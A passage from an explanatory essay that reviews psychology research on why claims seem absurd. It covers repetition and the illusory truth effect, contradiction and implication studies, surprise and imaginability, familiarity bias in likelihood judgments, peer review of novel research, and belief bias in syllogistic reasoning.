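- repetition first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

The models differ most when K is 1, meaning that everyone knows the statement to be false. The first formula then gives zero, so repetition would have no effect on knowledge-first readers. The second gives F, which is the probability that repetition-first readers would call the statement true.

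The repetition-first model fitted the combined data better than the original knowledge-first model, but Schmidt and Heck could not reject a version of the knowledge-first model in which people know more about the true statements than about the false ones. In some analyses, that version did better. The repetition-first model also has trouble with the most absurd claims. Schmidt and Heck's estimates of F for repeated statements were mostly between 0.05 and 0.26, so if F were the same for every statement, at least 5% of people should call the Earth a perfect square after hearing the claim again. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook found no detectable rise in belief for such statements. People may rely less on repetition when a statement is that absurd, but then the effect of repetition would depend on knowledge.

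The effect of repetition also depended on how many statements people expected to be true. In the third experiment, participants who were told that a quarter of the statements were true called 19% of the known falsehoods true when they were new and 25% when they were repeated. Among those told that three quarters were true, the figures were 29% and 44%. Schmidt and Heck take this as a reason not to interpret F as a pure measure of fluency. The result also suggests that repetition helps a strange claim less when the audience expects to hear false claims.

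### More repetitions and longer exposure

The main weakness of this evidence is that participants encountered each absurd statement only a few times, usually within an hour, whereas people live with some ideas for decades. If disbelief fades slowly with exposure, a short experiment would greatly underestimate how much of it comes from unfamiliarity.

The experiments with the most repetitions do not point to a large hidden effect of familiarity, though they used plausible trivia rather than strange claims. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, 57 people rated the truth of statements a week after seeing them up to 27 times. On a six-point scale, the average rating was 3.64 for new statements, 4.26 for those seen once, 4.78 for those seen nine times and 4.87 for those seen 27 times. The first exposure raised ratings by 0.62, and the next 26 together added 0.61. Hassan and Barber found no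 statistically significant gain beyond nine exposures.

If 27 repetitions also have twice the effect of one on absurd claims, which is a guess, f in the formula doubles. Belief in the statement that 5% believed would then rise to 8.5% with the lower estimate, or to 16% with the higher one, so most people would still reject it.

Repetition can also reduce belief. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview that claimed up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition in itself made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect the speaker was trying to persuade them, which reduced their belief. Something similar may happen with liking. A meta-analysis that Hassan and Barber cite found that people like a neutral object more with each exposure until about the 62nd, and less after that.

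Even when repetition raises belief in a false claim, people may not act on that belief. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, a study of COVID-19 vaccination, participants who saw false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate than did participants who saw them once (2.56 against 2.18, d = 0.33). The two groups did not differ in their intentions to get vaccinated.

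Studies with long delays measure how long the effect of a few exposures lasts, so they do not show what happens when the exposures continue. In one experiment that Zajdler and Schnuerch reanalysed, people differed in the size of the effect immediately after exposure (a standard deviation of 0.29) but hardly at all a month later (0.02). A person who is unusually easy to sway immediately after exposure may therefore be about average a few weeks later.

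The evidence on exposure over months or years is mostly personal accounts. In *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, former believers in a flat Earth described communities that constantly repeated the same slogans, memes and arguments, including arguments that others had already refuted. One remembered thinking that "all of this stuff sounds right".

These people had come to accept a claim that most people find absurd, and repetition may have helped. But they also repeatedly heard reasons to believe it, such as that the horizon looks flat and that nobody can feel the Earth spinning, from a community they had joined. The same problem affects any idea that stops seeming strange over a generation, because people who grow up with it usually learn the case for it too. Since they gain evidence or arguments along with familiarity, we can't use their greater belief to measure how much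 of the earlier disbelief was a disfluency penalty.

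## Is finding a claim absurd the same as finding it hard to process?

A few repetitions barely reduce disbelief in an absurd claim, so the disbelief may have little to do with how hard the claim is to process. Or repetition may relieve only one kind of difficulty. Someone who has read five times that the Earth is a perfect square takes in the sentence quickly but still can't see how it could be true. To decide between these explanations, we need to know whether difficulty causes the feeling of absurdity, results from it, or is separate from it.

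### Seeming false and being hard to follow

Simple sums show that a claim can seem absurd without being hard to process, and vice versa. "6253 + 4773 = 11,026" is slow to take in, and most people have no feeling about whether it is right until they have added it up. "2 + 2 = 5" takes no effort and seems false at once. Loev (2022), in *Affectivism about intuitions*, calls the second experience a negative intuition. A particular proposition seems false and the person feels pushed to reject it, though they can resist. This is more than lacking a feeling that the proposition is true.

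Pale print seems to leave people undecided. *Processing of veracity cues* (2025) points out that in Reber and Schwarz's experiment with coloured statements about cities, students judged the hard-to-read statements true at about chance level and the easy ones true more often. People reject 2 + 2 = 5 outright, though the comparison is a little unfair, since the students knew too little about the cities to reject anything. Newman and colleagues' unrelated photographs did push belief below a baseline, but only slightly. Neither result looks much like the flat rejection of an absurd claim.

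### Contradictions that people answer quickly

The best evidence that finding a claim absurd differs from finding it hard to process comes from statements that are easier to process yet seem less true. Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, tested how people judge a statement after reading one that contradicts it. For example, someone might read that lithium is the lightest metal and later see the claim that sodium is. The first statement has already brought metals and lightness to mind, so the second should be easier to process than a claim on a new topic. If ease of processing alone determined how true a claim seems, the second statement should also seem truer.

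The 89 participants judged such contradictions less true than new statements. They also answered the contradictions faster, and response speed is the usual measure of how easy a statement is to process. Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, take this to rule out any explanation based purely on fluency.

A defender of fluency theory could reply that a response time covers the whole judgment, including the decision. Remembering the lithium sentence can help a person answer "false" quickly, even though they may still have felt a moment of difficulty on reading about sodium. The result rules out the idea that people believe whatever they process fastest, but it doesn't show that they felt no difficulty. Any such difficulty would have come from a clash with something they had read, though, which is closer to the knowledge account than to the disfluency account.

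Mikell and Powell point out another problem with the set-up of Unkelbach and Rom's experiment, and of a similar one with 45 participants that Silva and others published in 2017. Nobody had warned the participants that the first statements might be false, so they may have taken them as facts. It would then be sensible to doubt a later statement that contradicted them.

In *Hearing a statement now and believing the opposite later* (2015), Garcia-Marques and colleagues told 58 people that half of the statements in the study were true and half false. When tested immediately, people rated statements that contradicted earlier ones as less true than new statements. After a week, they rated the contradictions as truer than new statements. Presumably they had forgotten what the original statements claimed, but the topics still felt familiar. Meaning and familiarity can evidently have opposite effects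 on whether a statement seems true, and familiarity may have the stronger effect once the meaning is forgotten.

### Exposure to an idea changes belief in what follows from it

A direct contradiction repeats most of the original's words, which makes it hard to separate the effects of wording and meaning. Mikell and Powell therefore used pairs of claims whose conflict takes some thought to notice. One of their false premises was that no American astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. The matching true test statement was that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. To notice the conflict, a reader has to work out that Columbia had astronauts aboard, that they would have died, and that 2003 came after 1986.

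They wrote 24 such pairs about history. In half, the premise implied that a true statement was false, and in the other half that a false statement was true. For instance, the premise that the Tour de France had taken place every year since 1903 implies that it went ahead during both world wars. Participants saw some of the premises and later rated statements on a six-point scale, including the implications of premises they hadn't seen.

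If exposure only makes related ideas easier to process, it should raise belief both in statements the premise implies are true and in statements it implies are false. Instead, participants believed more in the wartime races and less in the loss of Columbia, as the premise implied. Both kinds of statement shared about a fifth of their words with the premise, so overlap in wording can't explain why belief rose for one kind and fell for the other.

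The three experiments had 1,020 participants in total after exclusions, and differed mainly in what participants first did with the premises. In the first, most participants judged whether each premise was true, so they might later have adjusted their answers to stay consistent. In the second, they rated how interesting the premises were, and in the third, they picked which of two statements an average person would find more believable. The third also included repeated reminders that the statements could be false, and questions to check that participants remembered this.

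The effects were small. When Mikell and Powell reduced the ratings to "true" or "false", the coefficients for implication in the three experiments were 0.281, 0.297 and 0.136. These are changes in the log odds, equivalent to factors of about 1.3, 1.3 and 1.15 in the odds. In the first two experiments, a contradicting premise would lower a statement that 50% of people believed to about 43%, leaving aside any general effect of exposure to related material. In the third, the effect of implication was not clearly different from zero in this analysis, but it narrowly was in the preregistered analysis of the full scale. The general effect of exposure was positive in each experiment but never clearly different from zero.

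People read a relevant falsehood once, knowing that it might be false. Their belief in a different statement changed by about the same factor as belief in an absurd statement changes after a few repetitions.

Mikell and Powell argue that fluency can't account for the drop, because nobody has worked out how reading one statement would make another harder to process except through its meaning. People often move between unrelated topics without trouble. Relative fluency, how easy a statement feels compared with others, doesn't seem to explain the drop either. The contradicted statements overlapped with their premises as much as the implied ones did, so they should have become easier to process too.

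The experiments give the knowledge account only qualified support. People found a true statement about Columbia less credible because it clashed with a falsehood they had read a few minutes earlier. A clash with a belief is evidence against a claim only if the belief is right, and the clash presumably feels much the same when the belief is wrong.

People also miss many conflicts between a claim and what they know. Mikell and Powell told one group that the premises were facts. Belief in the premises then rose by 1.19 on the model's scale, while accuracy about their implications fell by only 0.35. Many participants evidently didn't infer the implications of what they had just learned. So a claim can contradict what a person knows without seeming odd to them, if it takes several steps of reasoning to see the conflict.

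### Familiar parts and first reactions

Strange ideas often have familiar parts. For example, a report that a machine has fallen in love contains only ordinary words. If ease of processing added up across the parts of a claim, the familiar parts should make the whole claim more believable.

McLennan (2023), in *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*, tested this with trivia. Participants might first read that the Nile flows northwards and later judge the false claim that the Nile is the longest river in Asia. Across three experiments, they judged fully repeated claims true more often than new ones, but judged partly repeated claims true about as often as new ones. McLennan had excluded any claim that fewer than 15% or more than 85% of people believed, so judgments could shift in either direction. Familiarity with the subject alone did not make participants more likely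 to judge a claim true, even when they had little knowledge to rule it out.

This agrees with referential theory, in which the links between concepts matter more than the concepts themselves. It also suggests that general familiarity can make a strange claim only somewhat more believable. For example, hearing about machines and about love every day would not make the combination much more believable.

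*Judging fast and slow* (2021) found that time pressure made no difference to the illusory truth effect, either for difficult statements or for easy ones where most people knew the answer. The paper had predicted that people in a hurry would rely more on repetition, as they should if absurdity were a quick reaction based on ease that knowledge corrected later. It concludes that there is no split between fast judgments based on fluency and slow ones based on knowledge. A null result can't settle such a broad question, but it leaves no reason to assume that people's snap reactions to a claim don't draw on what they know.

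### Difficulty as a symptom of disbelief

The experiments so far changed how easy a statement was to process and then measured belief. Belief can also affect how easy a statement is to process. *Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments, with 712 participants in all, on whether people find a statement easier to process because they already know it is true.

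Participants judged true statements and calculations easier to read than false ones. Someone who knows that 7 + 5 is 12 would tend to find "7 + 5 = 13" slightly harder to read, even though the print is just as clear. The same held when participants listened to calculations, and one experiment found an effect of truth that did not depend on how familiar the statements were.

In a large replication, the difference in reading ease between true and false statements disappeared when participants did not know whether the statements were true. Ease therefore depended on what participants believed rather than on actual truth, so reading difficulty is not a direct sign that a statement is false.

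How much weight a feeling of difficulty deserves therefore depends on what the person already knows. Someone who thinks a claim is false, notices that it reads awkwardly, and takes the awkwardness as a further reason for doubt has counted the same knowledge twice. If they can't say what is wrong with the claim, the awkwardness may be their only sign of something they know, and then it is reasonable to give it some weight. If they know nothing about the subject, Nahon and colleagues' result suggests that the awkwardness is no evidence of whether the claim is true.

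### When no explanation comes to mind

A claim can be easy to read and contradict nothing in particular, yet still leave a person wondering how it could be true. Researchers who study surprise have examined this kind of difficulty more closely than those who study repetition.

In *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, Foster and Keane (2013) gave 40 students short stories with odd endings. In one, Rebecca goes for a swim at the beach, dries herself and notices that her skin has turned red. In another version, it has turned turquoise. The sentences are equally simple, but sunburn explains the first and nothing obvious explains the second. Students rated their surprise from 1 to 7, averaging 3.92 for endings like the first and 5.73 for endings like the second.

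Turquoise skin is also much rarer than red skin, so rarity alone could explain this difference. The other half of the experiment is more informative. Before rating their surprise, some students answered two simple questions about each story, while others wrote down the first explanation they could think of. Those who wrote an explanation were less surprised (4.40 against 5.27), although they had learned nothing new about Rebecca. A second experiment with 60 students found a smaller difference in the same direction (5.09 against 5.56).

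In a longer paper, *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, Foster and Keane propose that surprise is a person's sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. Losing a wallet is surprising but easy to explain, since it could have fallen out or been stolen. The only explanation they could think of for losing the belt you are wearing was airport security. As their account predicts, people who had to find three explanations for a familiar kind of mishap were more surprised than people who had to find one.

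Foster and Keane cite work by Teigen and Keren to show that surprise doesn't always follow low probability, as a rival view holds it does. In one example, a runner called Erik is one of seven equal runners, so he has a 14% chance of winning, but nobody is much surprised when he does. If he is instead running second behind a strong leader, his win is surprising, and people sometimes found it more surprising than the win among equals even when his chance had been higher.

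Findings about surprise may not apply to absurdity, because the students accepted the stories as given and nobody asked whether they believed them. Someone who reads about turquoise skin in a newspaper can also avoid the work of explaining it by deciding that it didn't happen.

Difficulty in explaining an event may also make it more surprising without making people think it less likely. Foster and Keane added keywords to their stories, some pointing towards an explanation and some away from it. Misleading keywords raised surprise. When 32 other people estimated the probability of the same outcomes, the keywords had no detectable overall effect, although people gave the familiar kind of outcome 37% on average and the unfamiliar kind 10%. With so few people, the study could have missed an effect on probability. Still, someone who asks "how on earth could that happen?" may be expressing difficulty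 in explaining the event more than doubt that it happened.

Failing to find an explanation for a claim is evidence against it to the extent that the person would have found one if the claim were true. Suppose an engineer and a novelist both find the same machine absurd. The engineer can see how a machine would work for 80% of the designs that do work and 20% of those that don't. If the engineer can't see how this one would work, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, which is a real reason for doubt. If the novelist's figures are 12% and 10%, the ratio is 0.88/0.90, or about 0.98, and the novelist should hardly change the odds.

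### Ease of imagining

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even when people don't explain how it could happen. Earlier studies had found that explaining a hypothetical event made it seem more likely, supposedly because people had built causal connections to it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, suspected that the event had merely become easier to picture. Before the 1976 election, Carroll asked students to imagine either that Jimmy Carter won or that Gerald Ford did. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did students who imagined Ford winning.

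Either man could obviously have won, so the experiment shows that imagination can tip a close judgment. It is weaker evidence about outcomes that people can hardly picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) came closer to testing such outcomes in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. They told students about a disease supposedly spreading on campus. Some were told of symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others of symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation.

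Compared with students who had only read about the disease, those who imagined having symptoms that were easy to picture thought they were more likely to catch it, and those who tried to imagine symptoms that were hard to picture thought they were less likely to. Trying and failing to picture an outcome made it seem less likely, although the failure had no bearing on whether the disease was spreading.

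Asking people to picture a strange future may therefore make it seem more credible if they can picture it easily, but less credible if they try and fail.

### What children call impossible

Children make a stronger version of this mistake. The psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children aged four to eight, and some adults, whether extraordinary events could happen in real life. The children agreed with the adults that impossible events couldn't happen, but they often also denied that improbable events could, such as finding an alligator under the bed. Shtulman and Carey suggest that young children mistake their inability to imagine circumstances that would allow such an event for evidence that no such circumstances exist.

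Brandon Goulding and Ori Friedman found signs that children also judge whether an event is possible by its similarity to events they know about. Children of five and six were more willing to say that an improbable event could happen if they had heard about a similar one than if they had heard about an unrelated one. The effect did not extend to impossible events. This method is close to the resemblance account of the absurdity heuristic, but the children compared an event with particular events they had heard of, while Yudkowsky had in mind a comparison with what a process typically produces.

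A child who hears that something similar has happened learns something about what can happen, so a child who then becomes more open to a claim isn't just responding to how easy it is to process. An adult who becomes more open to a claim for the same reason is usually right to do so.

Adults in Shtulman and Carey's study accepted that improbable events are possible, so people do mostly learn that something can happen even if they can't think how. They seem to learn less well that it may even be likely. The students in the disease experiment were adults, and so were the people who found turquoise skin less surprising once they had made up a reason for it. Treating events they can't explain as unlikely works tolerably for adults in everyday cases, because they know many precedents and causes. But when an event has no precedent, they have little more to compare it with than a six-year-old does.

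### Three sources of one feeling

A single claim can seem absurd for several reasons at once. Loev mentions the proposition that there are as many even numbers as natural numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on), which seems false to some people and true to others. Mathematicians say that two collections have equally many members if the members can be paired off with none left over, and in that sense the proposition is true. The concept is unfamiliar to someone who doesn't know this definition, and even someone who knows it may not see how the pairing could work until they see 1 paired with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on.

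Even then, the claim conflicts with the rule everyone knows, that a part is smaller than the whole. That rule holds for every collection anyone has ever counted. To resolve the conflict, a person has to see that the rule holds only for finite collections, and hearing the claim a hundred times would not show them that.

A sense of absurdity can outlast the reason for it. Many philosophers report that it still seems true to them that every condition picks out a set of exactly the things that meet it, although Russell's paradox has convinced them that this is false. Similarly, a true claim can presumably still seem absurd to someone who has heard a good argument for it. The table lists what would remove each source of the feeling, but the feeling itself may take longer to fade.

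| Source of the feeling | What would remove it | Does it carry evidence against the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wording or concepts | Plainer wording, a definition, an example, or repeated exposure | Very little, because a true claim can be just as unfamiliar as a false one |
| No available explanation | A credible account of how the claim could be true | Some, if the person knows the subject well enough that they would probably have found an explanation; otherwise almost none |
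| Conflict with known facts | Showing that the supposed fact is wrong, or that it doesn't apply to this case | Yes, in proportion to how certain the fact is and how clearly it excludes the claim |

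## Do people mark down unfamiliar ideas and arguments with strange conclusions?

Most of the experiments so far asked people to judge single sentences. People also compare possible events, choose between proposals, and decide whether to accept arguments whose conclusions they find hard to believe. Unfamiliarity and strangeness can count against an idea in these judgments too, although one of the best experiments found that reviewers rated proposals from outside their own field more favorably.

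### Comparing familiar and unfamiliar events

In January 1999, Duke University's basketball and fencing teams were both due to host the University of North Carolina. Duke students follow basketball closely and mostly know little about fencing. Fox and Levav (2000), in *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment*, asked business students at Duke in which sport Duke was more likely to win, and 75% chose basketball. They asked a second group in which sport North Carolina was more likely to win, and 44% chose basketball.

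These answers are inconsistent. Suppose a student gives Duke a 70% chance of winning in basketball and 60% in fencing. North Carolina's chances are then 30% in basketball and 40% in fencing, so North Carolina is more likely to win in fencing. Whatever numbers the student picks, basketball can't be the likelier win for both teams, because their chances add up to 100% in each sport. If 75% of students think Duke is more likely to win at basketball than at fencing, only about 25% should think the same of North Carolina. The two shares total 119% instead of 100%.

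The question didn't allow ties, so some students may have thought the chances were equal and ticked the sport they knew. Breaking ties this way would be a milder fault than holding two contradictory beliefs, but it would still favour the familiar event.

Fox and Levav found the same pattern in other comparisons. In each row of the table, one group chose the more likely of two events, and another group chose the more likely of the two opposites.

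| Familiar subject, compared with unfamiliar subject | Chose the familiar event | Chose its opposite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke basketball, fencing | 75% | 44% | 119% |
| Well-known mutual fund, lesser-known fund | 73% | 38% | 111% |
| Weather in the students' own city, in a town in Oklahoma | 50% | 63% | 113% |
| Oscar for best picture, for best foreign film | 76% | 48% | 124% |
| US presidential election, British election | 64% | 76% | 140% |
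| Local college basketball, distant college basketball | 59% | 74% | 133% |

Their explanation is that people who compare two events think about the reasons each might happen and neglect the reasons it might not. They build on support theory, which treats a judged probability as a balance of evidence:

judged probability = support for the event / (support for it + support against it)

Fox and Levav imagine a financial analyst who can think of many good arguments for and against a rise in American unemployment, but only one or two vague ones each way for Djibouti. If the support is 8 on each side for America and 2 on each side for Djibouti, the probability of a rise is 50% in both countries. But an analyst who compares only the support for a rise, 8 to 2, will judge a rise more likely in America, and the same comparison will lead the analyst to choose America again when asked where unemployment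 will not rise.

Another of their experiments produced the bias without any difference in familiarity. People read about two employees suspected of stealing a laptop. Three facts pointed towards the first man's guilt and three towards his innocence, while the six facts about the second pointed neither way. In one group 79% thought the first man more likely to be guilty, and in another 41% thought him more likely to be innocent. So the bias seems to come from having more to say about something, as people usually do when it is familiar, and ease of reading need not play any part.

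Asking people for a probability makes it harder for them to ignore the other side. When people compared the next elections in America and Britain, 64% thought a Democratic victory more likely than a Labour one, but when others gave each party's chances as a percentage, 64% gave Labour the higher figure. The total in the table fell from 140% to 109% for the elections, and from 133% to 88% for college basketball, where the bias disappeared. The election groups had only about 21 people each, but the basketball result came from 305 students.

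None of these events was strange, and support theory suggests that ignorance alone doesn't produce strong disbelief. A person who can think of equally little for and against an event should put its probability at 50%. Someone who gives odds of 1,000 to 1 against a claim must be thinking of something that supports the opposite. But the opposite of an outlandish forecast is often that life goes on much as before, and people can easily think of support for that.

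### Rating new ideas at work

Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch (2023), in *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?*, tested whether employees prefer ideas they already know. At a large car manufacturer, 210 engineers and marketing staff each judged ten ideas for new products, rating how familiar and how good each idea was on five-point scales. After adjustment for differences between the employees and between the ideas, each extra point of familiarity was associated with a quality rating 0.204 points higher.

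This is only a correlation. Employees may have remembered the ideas they liked, or known some of them well enough to see their merits. So in a follow-up, each employee rated one of the ten ideas again, chosen at random. The average value score rose sharply, from 2.59 to 3.57, but there was no control group. By then the employees had seen the other ideas to compare it with, and they may have wondered why they were seeing this one twice.

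The third study, of 283 students, had a proper control group. Some students read an idea about bicycles, spent about six minutes on unrelated tasks, and then rated the same idea. The others rated the bicycle idea after first reading a different one that earlier participants had judged about as good. Seeing the idea before raised its rating by 0.436 points on a seven-point scale, or about 7% of the scale's length. In the follow-up at the car company, ratings rose by about 25% of the length of its scale, so much of that rise was probably not due to familiarity.

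The studies don't separate belief in an idea from liking it. The students said whether they agreed with the idea, whether it was valuable and whether the company should carry it out, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. They didn't ask whether the idea would work. Psychologists have long known that people come to like things they have seen before, and an increase in liking would be enough to explain the result. Greul and colleagues also mention reduced uncertainty and the impression that other people approve of the idea as possible explanations, but they did not measure any of these. The experiment also doesn't show that people mark down new ideas, because it compared a new idea with a familiar one and had no neutral case.

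Outside the laboratory, familiarity and knowledge are hard to separate. Greul and colleagues describe how Heinrich Dreser, who ran a laboratory at Bayer, had to choose between two new substances in 1897. He rejected aspirin and picked heroin for further tests. They suggest that familiarity may have swayed him, because he had worked on similar derivatives of morphine, but they admit that nobody can reconstruct his reasons. He also knew far more about that kind of drug, so his choice may have rested on knowledge and not just on a feeling of ease.

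### Reviewers and novel research

Scientists who review grant proposals are knowledgeable, and their verdicts affect which new ideas get tried. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment within a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored the likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them, for a total of 2,130 scores. To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team counted how many pairs of keywords had never appeared together in the biomedical literature.

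The more novel proposals got lower scores. After adjustment for topic, the applicant's record and the presentation, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, or about one standard deviation. A straight line describes the pattern poorly, however, because scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the most novel fifth accounted for the drop. This part of the analysis used only the 689 scores for proposals from within the university.

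The experiment's other main result doesn't fit the disfluency account well. Reviewers whose own work was furthest from a proposal's subject scored it about one point higher than those who worked closest to it. If unfamiliar material seemed worse, the outsiders should have been harsher. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists noticed more of the flaws. The outsiders were also no harsher than the specialists on novel proposals in particular. They were all accomplished medical researchers, so they may have found the proposals easy enough to read, but they certainly knew the subject less well. Because reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals, the result about outsiders is firmer than the one about novelty, which nobody can vary without changing the proposal in other ways.

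Other evidence from funding suggests that reviewers are cautious about novelty or risk. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a study of a Swiss programme in which scientists with more novel work received lower ratings and fewer awards. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, had reviewers score proposals based on invented comments, and the risks in those comments predicted the scores better than the strengths did. Those reviewers were responding to problems stated in the comments, which is different from marking down a proposal because it feels odd.

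Journals seem more receptive to novelty. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They called a paper novel if it cited some journals that are rarely cited together, and conventional if most of its combinations were common, so a paper could be both. The average acceptance rate was 32%. Journals accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. The papers that did best therefore usually cited a few unusual combinations of journals among mostly common ones.

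Editors were responsible for much of the preference for novelty. When outside reviewers were equally enthusiastic, editors at *Cell*, a leading biology journal, accepted the most novel fifth of papers at a rate 18.1 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth. The reviewers showed no strong preference for or against novelty.

The data have a serious gap, because Teplitskiy and colleagues could usually measure novelty only for papers that were eventually published, and about half of the papers that *Cell* rejected were missing. If novel papers have more trouble getting published elsewhere after a rejection, the missing papers would include many novel ones, and the true advantage of novelty would be smaller than measured. The researchers found similar results when they checked submissions for which they had the original manuscript, but this check covered only part of the *Cell* data.

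*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared 8,586 papers that the machine learning conference ICLR accepted between 2017 and 2025 with 13,716 that it rejected. The two groups had almost identical averages (0.760 and 0.762) on a measure of how disruptive papers later proved to be, and review scores barely predicted which accepted papers would be disruptive. This suggests that reviewers neither punish disruptive work nor recognise it. However, disruptive papers did not necessarily look strange when they were submitted.

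### When a lower score is a bias

A reviewer who gives a novel proposal a low score may be right. Suppose half of the conventional projects in a field succeed but only a fifth of the novel ones do, and each success is equally beneficial. An accurate reviewer would score the novel proposals lower, and anyone who looked only at the scores would see a penalty for novelty. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an explanation like this, because they had no measure of how good the proposals were.

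Unbiased reviewing could also explain the difference between funders and journals. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which reviewers are unbiased and value work that changes their minds. Such work has to be surprising, so reviewers doubt it at first, and a proposal has no results to overcome that doubt. Suppose a reviewer gives a hypothesis odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A finished paper might bring evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, which would raise the odds to 20 to 9, or 69%. The same reviewer could reasonably turn down the proposal and welcome the paper.

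How funding agencies combine reviewers' scores could also matter. *Choose Your Moments* (2023) argues that novel ideas are less likely to get high ratings from every reviewer, so an agency that funds the proposals with the best average scores will tend to pass them over. However, Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found the same for novel papers.

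To show that reviewers are biased against novel projects, researchers need to know how the projects turned out. If novel projects did better than conventional ones with the same score, the reviewers must have marked the novel ones down too far. This is hard to check because scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, came closest to such a test. They studied 103,164 cycles of standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health and asked which ones the agency renewed. They compared the riskiest tenth with the least risky tenth, using four measures of risk:

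| Measure of risk | Fall in the renewal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The work disrupted earlier research | 11.1 |
| The results were extreme, either breakthroughs or failures | 9.5 |
| The scientist had moved away from earlier work | 6.9 |
| The topic stood apart from what others in the field studied | 4.0 |

Novelty, measured separately, was associated with *higher* renewal rates. That fits Gross and Bergstrom's model, since scientists who apply for a renewal have results to show. It also suggests that studies of "risky" research and studies of "novel" research may be measuring different things.

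Some of the penalty for risk is probably deserved, because one of the measures counts complete failures, which an agency has good reason not to renew. As evidence that the penalty is too large, Azoulay and Greenblatt report that patents cited the riskier renewed grants more often than the safer ones. This is suggestive, but the risky grants that won renewal may have been unusually good. A more generous agency would also have funded the ones that narrowly missed renewal, and those could have been much worse.

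### Valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions

Judging a proposal involves several questions, including whether the idea is true, useful and feasible. Logic puzzles allow a cleaner test because people have to judge only whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The right answer doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is actually true, but people often reject valid arguments for conclusions they think are false. Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for this tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

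Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students four short passages on topics such as police dogs and smoking. Each passage contained two premises, and the students had to assume that everything in it was true and say whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. One valid argument, slightly simplified, had a believable conclusion: no cigarettes are cheap, and some addictive things are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Swapping cigarettes and addictive things keeps the argument valid but leads to a conclusion that most people doubt: no addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive.

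Invalid arguments used the same premises with the wrong conclusion. From "no addictive things are cheap" and "some cigarettes are cheap", it doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Expensive cigarettes might be the only addictive things there are. These are the shares of students who accepted each kind of argument:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
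| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

When logic and belief agreed, students gave the right answer 92% of the time. When they conflicted, it was 27%.

Earlier researchers suggested that people make such errors because they misread the premises, such as by taking "all A are B" to mean that all B are A. Evans and colleagues ruled this out by using only premises that mean the same in reverse, such as "no cigarettes are cheap". Unfamiliar wording can't explain the results either, because the believable and unbelievable conclusions contain almost the same words in a different order. The difference therefore comes from what the students knew about cigarettes.

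The students' explanations suggest that many judged the conclusion more than the argument. Of the 13 who rejected the valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, only two mentioned both relevant premises in explaining why, and eight brought up irrelevant information. Six of the 11 who accepted it mentioned both premises. This is weak evidence, because the reasons people give afterwards may not be the ones that moved them.

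Outside a logic test, it can be sensible to doubt an argument because its conclusion seems false, since a premise may be wrong. The students' mistake was to do this after being told to assume the premises were true.

### Poorer reasoning or a higher threshold?

The students accepted 92% of believable conclusions whether or not the argument was valid, but they accepted unbelievable conclusions 46% of the time when the argument was valid and 8% when it was invalid. For decades, many psychologists took this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they doubt. On one account, people accept believable conclusions without examining the argument, and examine it only when the conclusion looks wrong. If so, finding a conclusion absurd would at least make people check the logic.

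Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged this in 2010. They argued that believability leaves people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments unchanged, and only shifts the threshold at which they say "valid". Their argument uses signal detection theory, which assumes that each argument gives a person some impression of strength. The impressions vary, but valid arguments seem stronger on average, and the person says "valid" whenever the impression is above the threshold:

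P(says "valid") = Φ(s − t)

- s is the average strength of that kind of argument, in standard deviations. It is 0 for invalid arguments and d for valid ones, so d measures how well the person can tell them apart.
- t is the threshold.
- Φ is the bell-curve function from Aktepe and Heck's formula for repetition.

When the conclusions were unbelievable, the students accepted 8% of the invalid arguments, so t is 1.41. They accepted 46% of the valid ones, so d − t is −0.10 and d is about 1.3. If the threshold t fell to −0.84, as might happen with believable conclusions, and d stayed the same, they would accept 80% of the invalid arguments and 98% of the valid ones. The gap between the two rates would shrink from 38 points to 18 even though the students could tell the arguments apart just as well, because there is less room for a gap when people accept nearly everything.

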